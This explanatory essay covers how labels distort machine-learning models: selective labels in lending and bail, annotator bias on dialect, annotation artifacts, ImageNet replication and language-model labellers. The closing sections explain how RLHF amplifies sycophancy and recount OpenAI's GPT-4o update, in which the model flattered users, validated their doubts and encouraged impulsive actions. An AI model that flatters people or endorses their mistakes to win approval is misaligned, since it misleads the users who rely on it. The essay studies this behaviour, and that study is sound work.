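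Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the researchers chose the participants for variety. But the participants' complaints were consistent, and they came from a part of the industry where written requirements are routine. Monitors on deployed systems can collect more training data, as Heyn and colleagues note, but without a measure of variety it is hard to specify which new cases the monitors should keep.

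### Outcomes that exist only for the people selected

Even a team that knows exactly which population its model will be used on may be unable to sample from it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that made very small loans. Loan officers decided on the applications, and the company recorded repayment for those they approved. If a model would have refused a borrower whom an officer had approved, the records showed whether that borrower defaulted, but if it would have approved someone whom an officer had refused, there was no loan and so no outcome to check.

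*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

Some invented numbers show what a model learns from such records. A hundred applicants have identical files. In conversation, 60 of them give the loan officer a convincing account of their business and 40 do not, but nobody writes this down. If all of them got loans, 5% of the convincing applicants and 40% of the others would default, which makes 19 people out of 100. The officer lends only to the 60. The records then show a default rate of 5% for people with this file, and a model trained on them will predict 5%. If the lender replaces the officer with the model, it will lend to all 100 and lose money on 19. In symbols, the model has learned

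P(default | x, loan granted)

where the lender needed P(default | x). As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain, such a model predicts outcomes for people in whom a human has already seen promise. The held-out test has the same blind spot. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that the error rate on labelled cases need not approach the error rate on everyone, even with unlimited data.

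Prejudice in lending decisions can lead a model to favour the group that was treated unfairly. If loan officers hold women to a higher standard than men with the same file, the women who get loans will tend to be the safer borrowers, and a model trained on repayment will rate women as lower risks. The hiring model instead copied the assessors' prejudice, because its labels were their opinions. A loan model trained to predict the officers' decisions would also have copied their prejudice.

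Importance weighting can be adapted to this situation by giving each approved application a weight of 1 divided by the probability of approval given x. If officers approve 20% of applications of a certain kind, each approved application counts as five. De-Arteaga and colleagues set out two conditions. First, among people with the same recorded features, approval must be unrelated to the outcome, which fails when officers act on useful information that is not in the file. In the example, all 60 borrowers would get the same weight, so the estimate would stay at 5%. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval, but decision-makers who are good at their jobs will reject all applicants of some kinds.

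### Using disagreement between decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a test called *contraction*, which uses differences in judges' leniency to allow for unrecorded information. Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, while a stricter judge hears 1,000 and releases 700, of whom 70 fail to return. To evaluate a model at the stricter judge's release rate, the test takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and removes the 200 the model ranks as riskiest. The court knows what happened to all the remaining 700, because the lenient judge released them. If 50 of them failed to return, the model's failure rate is 5% of all cases, compared with the stricter judge's 7%.

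The comparison is fair only if chance decides which judge hears which case, so that the two caseloads are alike. The lenient judge must also have heard enough cases. The test cannot assess the model at release rates above 90%, and it assumes the model would also have detained the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. If the model would have released some of them, the test makes it look more cautious than it is.

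The failure rate also excludes people whom a court detained needlessly. D'Amour makes a parallel point about loans. When a lender approves someone who defaults, the lender bears most of the cost and the mistake appears in the data, but the data don't show when it harms an applicant by refusing someone who would have repaid.

D'Amour explains newer results by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) that count both kinds of mistake. Let a loan to a defaulter cost 1 and a refusal of someone who would have repaid cost c. Let u be the share of all applicants whom the officers refused but the model would accept. Each of these people would either default, in which case the model is wrong at a cost of 1, or repay, in which case the officer was wrong at a cost of c. With data from a single group of officers, the difference in average cost between model and officers therefore lies somewhere in a range of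 width

(1 + c) × u

With c = 1 and u = 10%, the width is 0.2, which may be too wide to tell whether the model is better or worse. A randomised trial that gives a model's advice to some officers and not others can measure exactly how much the advice improves decisions. Randomisation gives both arms the same share of applicants who would repay, so that unknown share cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other. The trial cannot determine how the model would perform alone, but pooling its two arms gives a narrower range for that performance than the comparison with the most lenient decision-makers that Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested. These results assume that a person's outcome depends only on the decision about them, not on who made it or what happened to other applicants.

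Chen and colleagues ask when differences between decision-makers could recover the missing outcomes exactly. Suppose a strict officer lends to 50 of 100 applicants, of whom 3 default, and a lenient one lends to 80 of 100 similar applicants, of whom 12 default. For two officers, their formula comes down to the extra defaults divided by the extra loans:

(12 − 3) / (80 − 50) = 30%

If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, this is the default rate among the 30 additional borrowers. It equals the rate for all 100 applicants only if those the officers disagree about are no riskier than the rest, but officers disagree mostly about doubtful cases. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for exact recovery overly strong and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail. In this example, 12 known defaults and 20 unknown outcomes put the true rate between 12% and 32%. *Identification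 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. It gets exact answers only by assuming that they did not and that every kind of case had a real chance of selection.

### When no decision-maker would say yes

Disagreement between judges does not help with defendants whom every judge detains. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest learning from the agreement instead. They train a second model to predict the human decision. If the predicted chance of selection is below a small threshold, they add the case to the training data with the outcome that the humans evidently expected. Weighting can then handle the remaining cases, provided that no unrecorded information affected selection among them.

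They tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the researchers had outcomes only for those referrals. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. With a threshold of 5%, the added cases did not change overall performance. Few referrals fell below the threshold, and the ordinary model already predicted low risk for the referrals that workers confidently screened out.

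The method mattered more in a partly simulated version of the data, where the researchers made screened-out cases much more common and set the outcome of every such case to "no placement". A model trained only on the observed outcomes failed badly on these cases, and a test restricted to labelled referrals did not reveal the failure. But the researchers assumed in this simulation that the workers were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work the possibility that experts agree because they share a misconception or a bias. In that case, their method would fill the gap in the sample with wrong labels.

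## How do annotators and their instructions change what a label means?

For some targets, there is no record that a developer could collect. Whether a comment is offensive or a photograph shows a throne is a matter of judgement, so developers usually pay people to supply the labels. These annotators make mistakes, and simple algebra shows which mistakes do lasting harm.

Let η (eta) be the true probability that a case with features x is positive, for example that a comment with certain wording is offensive. Suppose that annotators miss a share b of the true positives and wrongly mark a share a of the true negatives. The label then comes out positive with probability

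(1 − b)η + a(1 − η)

and a model with enough data learns this number in place of η. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives an equivalent expression for classifiers with two possible answers.

With perfect labels, a system that flags anything above 0.5 would not flag a comment with η = 0.4.

- If annotators get 20% of both kinds of case wrong, the model learns 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and still leaves it alone.
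- If annotators miss nothing but wrongly mark 30% of the harmless comments by one group of writers, the model learns 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 for that group and flags the comment.

As long as a + b is below 1, the system flags a comment whenever η exceeds

(0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

When a and b are equal, the cut-off is always 0.5, so symmetric noise pulls every probability towards 0.5 but doesn't change any decision. If a = 0.3 and b = 0 for one group of writers, their cut-off drops to 0.29, although nobody decided to hold them to a stricter standard.

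As with the hiring model, a held-out test labelled by the same annotators would give a model a higher score for making the error. Among that group's comments with η = 0.4, a model that flags everything agrees with 58% of the labels but is right only 40% of the time.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) separates this kind of noise from uncertainty in the cases themselves. Even with perfect labelling, η can lie between 0 and 1, because the features may not fully determine the label. The calculation assumes, however, that each case has a true label.

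### How annotators read dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a pattern much like the 30% example in two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not confined to them. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

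They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not marked offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection classified as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates were calculated by treating the annotators' labels as correct, so they don't count harmless tweets that the annotators had mislabelled.

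The classifier with the 46.3% false-positive rate was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), measured against the annotators' labels, so comparing accuracy by group would have been misleading. Presumably the annotators had marked most of the tweets in African American English as offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually agreed with them.

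These results do not prove that the annotators were wrong, since the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. The smaller collection came from a search using a list of hate-speech terms, so it was not a typical sample of either dialect. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Their experiment on annotators does not depend on that assumption, because it kept the tweets the same and changed the instructions. Separate groups of workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged tweets in African American English offensive to anyone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when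 told to consider race.

So the labels depended on what annotators knew about the speaker. It is harder to tell whether the lower figures are more accurate. Three-quarters of the workers identified as White, and some may have answered partly to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues note. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) separately found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

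### Five versions of one labelling task

Changes to the instructions can affect the labels without adding any information. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each tweet received three ratings per version.

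| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

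Annotators found a quarter more hate speech under arrangement D than under A. Kern and colleagues suspect that A is the most common arrangement in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Survey researchers had seen similar effects for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, explain them through *satisficing*, or settling for a good-enough answer to save effort. When a survey asks people to select all the options that apply, they often pick one or two reasonable ones and barely look at the rest. An annotator who sees both questions together may likewise tick "hate speech" and move on. Kern and colleagues suggest that seeing the categories side by side may instead make annotators think too hard about the difference between them. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

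They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each arrangement and compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For offensive language, models trained on B, C, D and E agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less well with models trained on A (0.68 to 0.75), so the single screen had changed what the models learned. For hate speech, predictions from all five agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, although the majority labels from the five arrangements had agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60. Much of the disagreement in the hate-speech labels was probably noise that training averaged out.

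It remains unclear which arrangement is best. Models trained on B scored better, which Eckman and colleagues cite as evidence that splitting the questions improves the data. But four-fifths of the labels in the combined test came from arrangements that split the questions, which puts a model trained on single-screen labels at a disadvantage regardless of their quality. Kern and colleagues conclude that no arrangement was clearly superior, and suggest using several and documenting each so that no single layout determines what counts as hate speech.

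### Correct labels that give away the answer

Annotation can also change what a model learns even when every label is right. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Crowd workers for SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind.

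Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from its premise without seeing the premise. The classifier was still right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied collection, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

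The workers' shortcuts left clues to the labels. Workers often wrote false statements by negating the premise, so "nobody" and "no" signalled a contradiction. They wrote true statements by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and possible but uncertain statements by adding a purpose or a cause. Length was also a clue, because hypotheses that followed from the premise tended to be short.

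Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines gave workers one example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the uncertain one said puppies were running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most strongly associated with true hypotheses in the dataset. Eckman and colleagues describe the same tendency in surveys, where respondents given only common examples leave out less common items.

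Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. Some drop is expected, because this split puts the pairs with misleading clues in the hard set. The model still scored far above chance on the hard pairs, so it had learned something about inference, though less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

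In the opening formula, a and b can both be zero here. Every pair can be labelled correctly, and a model trained on the collection can still learn that negation means contradiction. This makes the fault hard to remove afterwards. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in the other two categories, which creates a new clue.

Later researchers tried to prevent such clues or to train models not to rely on them. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists several changes to annotation, including encouraging more varied writing and collecting examples over several rounds, but notes that they make annotation slower and more expensive. It explores changes to training instead. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that examples written by language models also contain give-away clues. Classifiers trained on the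 clues in one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar clues that are less common in SNLI.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. Its training method gives less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. Removing this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. But SNLI's test pairs contain the same clues, so test accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has stopped using those clues.

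### Keeping the images that annotators agree on

Dataset builders often use agreement between annotators to decide which examples to keep. For ImageNet, the photograph collection discussed earlier, researchers gathered images from the web and showed each to several crowd workers, who selected those that matched a given category. The researchers kept images with a high *selection frequency*, the share of workers who selected the image.

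Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to make a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, closely reproduced the original instructions, and matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, although models should have scored about the same if the copy had been exact. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

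Recht and colleagues found that later models gained slightly more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. If a decade of tuning models to the old test set had caused the lower accuracy on the new images, later models should have gained less on them. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in annotation instead, and built two more test sets by applying stricter filters to the same candidate images.

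| Filter | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled images. Changing how much agreement was required therefore moved accuracy by 14 points without making any label wrong. With a strict filter, the label "throne" means a photograph that nearly everyone recognises at once as a throne, and a high score shows that a model can recognise such photographs.

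The accuracy drop on the matched set was still puzzling, since its images had about the same selection frequency as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so every estimate was noisy. The original images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came from a pool with many poor images. A new image that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre image that had scored high by chance.

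Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads each time, those coins have the same record as the rigged ones but are still fair. In a simple model of the process with n workers per image, a share n / (n + k) of the matched set resembles the original images and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where k depends on how widely quality varies. With k = 4, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, that share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

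They then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, they estimated that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. They also found the bias in the original team's data, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

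The cause of the remaining 3.6 points is uncertain. The correction ignores that some workers select more images than others. Standards may also have shifted over the years between the two projects. If so, the original images had passed both the old and new standards, while the replacements had passed only the new one.

I think the reanalysis settles why the matched set was harder, but not whether models should cope with harder images. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people classify images from both test sets. On object categories, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original images and 11% higher on the new ones. The new images therefore seem to have lowered accuracy more for the models of 2020 than for people. These results don't describe current image models, but the filter's effect on the test doesn't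 depend on which model is tested.

### When language models do the labelling

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label text because they are cheaper than crowd workers. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) audited three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tweet-labelling tasks and found three patterns of error.

*Leniency bias* is reluctance to apply a harmful label. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly marked only 3.1% of the inoffensive ones. *Overcorrection* is applying a harmful label too readily. Mistral missed 5.1% of the hate speech but applied the label to 60.4% of tweets that contained none. *Neutrality bias* is a tendency to shift labels from strong positions towards the middle. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, human annotators labelled 67.5% as expressing opposition, compared with 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9%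 for the other two models.

Zephyr's results on hate speech show why a correct total is weak evidence. It estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful, exactly the human figure, while missing 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marking 23.9% of the others. The opening formula shows how the errors cancelled:

0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 0.43

In a collection with less hate speech, the same error rates would give too high a total.

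Kotte also tried four prompts, and none fixed the errors across all models and tasks. Asking Mistral to be responsible and avoid harm lowered its estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the human figure. Asking it to reason first raised the estimate to 53.9%. A prompt affects a language model's labels much as a screen layout affects a person's, so it needs the same documentation. The audit covered only three models with about seven billion parameters each, all much less capable than the best current models. The three models differed in too many ways for Kotte to say whether their safety training caused the errors.

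Newer models have faults of this kind too. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared seven language models with crowd workers on news comments, and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 on all 1.25 million. Of the comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

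This mistake could change the result of a study. People address one another more often deep in a thread, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 in the crowd's. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a 5% sample, about two-thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku each reply's parent comment made the false rise larger.

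They also prove a more general version of the opening calculation. If errors are equally common everywhere, a difference between groups of comments is multiplied by 1 − a − b, so it keeps its direction as long as a + b is below 1. But errors that vary with a comment's place in the thread can create a trend or reverse one. Even a labeller with high overall agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 where 1 is perfect, could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

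Eckman and colleagues warn that annotators who check the model's suggested labels may trust them too much and leave errors in place. Yue and Vance instead collect human labels for a carefully chosen sample and use them to correct the estimate. In their simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's rising trend.

### Is disagreement between annotators a mistake?

All these comparisons treat some set of human labels as correct, usually the majority's. The rationale is that individual errors tend to cancel. If each annotator has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. Yue and Vance's data fit this account. Replies to toxic comments were 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when one worker labelled each comment, and 2.39 times as likely when labels were decided by majority vote. Voting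 reduced the noise that had hidden part of the pattern.

Majority voting makes an error more likely when most annotators share it. Suppose 60% of a workforce would misread a harmless phrase from an unfamiliar dialect as offensive. A majority vote among three annotators would then mislabel it 65% of the time, among five 68%, and among a large enough panel almost always. Larger panels also give the same wrong label more consistently, which a developer may mistake for a sign of quality.

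Other researchers dispute the idea that there is always one right answer. Kotte cites Plank (2022) and Davani and colleagues (2022) for the argument that forcing a consensus hides real variation in human judgement. If 60 people in 100 find a joke acceptable and 40 find it offensive, a majority label records only "acceptable". A model trained on the individual ratings can also learn that 40% found the joke offensive. Kern and colleagues allow for both views in interpreting their results. If there is one true label, the effects of the screen are noise. If the labels from every arrangement are equally valid, the researcher's choice of arrangement changed the concept that the model learned.

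That second interpretation seems weak for the screen experiment. Annotators were randomly assigned to the arrangements, and their considered views of hate speech seem unlikely to depend on the order of the questions. People can disagree on principle about whether a joke is offensive, but a difference caused by fatigue or the position of a button doesn't reflect that kind of disagreement.

Disagreement between annotators is easier to interpret when they have better information. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call African American English offensive than workers who saw only the tweet, so some of the original labels probably reflected ignorance. Context can matter even more. Yue and Vance report that the original crowd workers, who saw each comment alone, called 7.2% of a set of replies toxic, while other workers who also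 saw the preceding comment called only 1.2% toxic. More votes from people who lacked the context would not have closed that gap. Disagreement that remains among careful, well-informed annotators is better evidence that the standard itself is in dispute.

Keeping every annotator's rating preserves the evidence for either view, although three ratings per item are too few to estimate how opinion divides. It also leaves open whose opinion should count, a question that also arises when people rate chatbot answers. Eckman and colleagues argue that labels should represent the judgements of the relevant population. A forum that wants its filter to protect a minority from abuse may decide to give that minority's judgements extra weight. It would then have to recruit annotators from the minority, because it can't work out the minority's views from other people's ratings.

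## What changes when the labels are human preferences?

A request for advice or a short story has no single right answer, so chatbot developers can't label it the way they would label a photograph. Instead, they ask people which of two answers they like better. They use these choices, called *preference data*, in *post-training*, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. They then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict raters' choices, and use its scores to train the first model further. Researchers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

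Raters make the same kinds of mistakes as other annotators, but RLHF can amplify those mistakes, while a classifier only reproduces them. RLHF trains the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

### From comparisons to scores

Let x be a prompt, and let y and y′ be two answers to it. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, gives each answer a number r, its reward, and assumes that raters prefer y to y′ with probability

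P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

If the rewards are equal, the probability that raters prefer y is 50%. It rises to 62% if y's reward is higher by 0.5, 73% if it is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer y. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

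The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. The reward also merges all the raters' reasons into one number. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this number may partly reflect features that merely correlate with the raters' choices and that nobody intended to reward.

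A much-studied example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference data will reward it. They consider pairs of answers in which one endorses a user's mistake and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive.

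Counting wins can give a different result. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer in nine of ten such pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The agreeable answers win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is −0.09 because the one nearly unanimous judgement outweighs the nine mild ones. The reward therefore slightly favours correction.

### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

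Developers next train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps keep it from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y|x) the probability under the new model. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

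where KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging.

The best π has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective shows why this is the best choice, because for each prompt the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. (Shapira and colleagues write the same formula with β standing for the inverse of the β used here.)

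Suppose that agreeable answers receive an unearned bonus of 0.5 and are otherwise as good as the rest. This corresponds to a mild bias, with 62 raters in 100 choosing the agreeable answer. The formula multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.5/β). If the starting model gave agreeable answers 10% of the time, the odds were 1 to 9, and the results are:

| β | Odds multiplied by | New share of agreeable answers |
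|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

With β = 0.1, a preference that 38% of raters did not share has produced a model that agrees 94% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting rate. A model that gave agreeable answers only 0.1% of the time would reach 13% under the same settings. The formula describes an ideal end point, but real reward models learn from limited data, and training usually stops before the optimum. The table therefore shows the direction and potential size of the effect rather than a forecast.

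Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples rose, the selected answers agreed with mistakes more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction.

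### Do raters prefer agreement?

Rewarding agreement is not always a mistake, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement that a good answer would not have given. They used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human comparisons. The gaps below show how many percentage points more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

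| Collection | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a log-odds of roughly 0.36. If none of that preference were deserved, the formula with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by more than 30. But much of it probably was deserved, because the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, they exceeded 14 points in both collections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn to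 flatter because raters like flattery.

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when raters choose sensibly. If most users in a collection make valid claims, raters will usually be right to prefer responses that agree with them, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Classifiers trained on the language-inference datasets likewise learned wrong rules from correct labels.

The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judged replies to their own messages, fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They suspect that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer answers that endorse it. However, the three collections also differ in prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

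Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as supportiveness and empathy because they were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They then wrote one set of scoring instructions that emphasised these values and another that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained using the first set agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained using the second.

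### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A bias towards agreement can stay hidden while other rewards outweigh it. For example, if correcting a mistake earns 0.6 for accuracy and endorsing it earns 0.5 for agreement, the correction earns 0.1 more. With β = 0.1, training then reduces the share of mistakes the model endorses from 10% to about 4%. If developers then halve the weight on accuracy, endorsing earns 0.2 more than correcting and the share rises to 45%, although the raters are no more biased than before.

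Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals at once. These include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

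Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

The tests before launch mostly looked good:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, gave generally good results. None of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.
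- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update was the testers' unease, and it decided to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that this was not the behaviour it wanted, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too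 much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test had much the same weakness as a held-out test labelled by biased annotators. Training rewarded answers that users liked, and the test measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy could do well on both. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model by another standard, but nobody had decided in advance how much their impressions should count.

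Unlike the hiring engineer, OpenAI had written its requirement down, in a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published ten weeks before the launch, listed giving critical feedback when appropriate as one of the document's principles. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quoted the aim of making models a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". In the version issued on 11 April, OpenAI (2025) also instructed models not to mislead users, whether by lying or by withholding information that mattered. OpenAI has said that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, describes sycophancy as prohibited.

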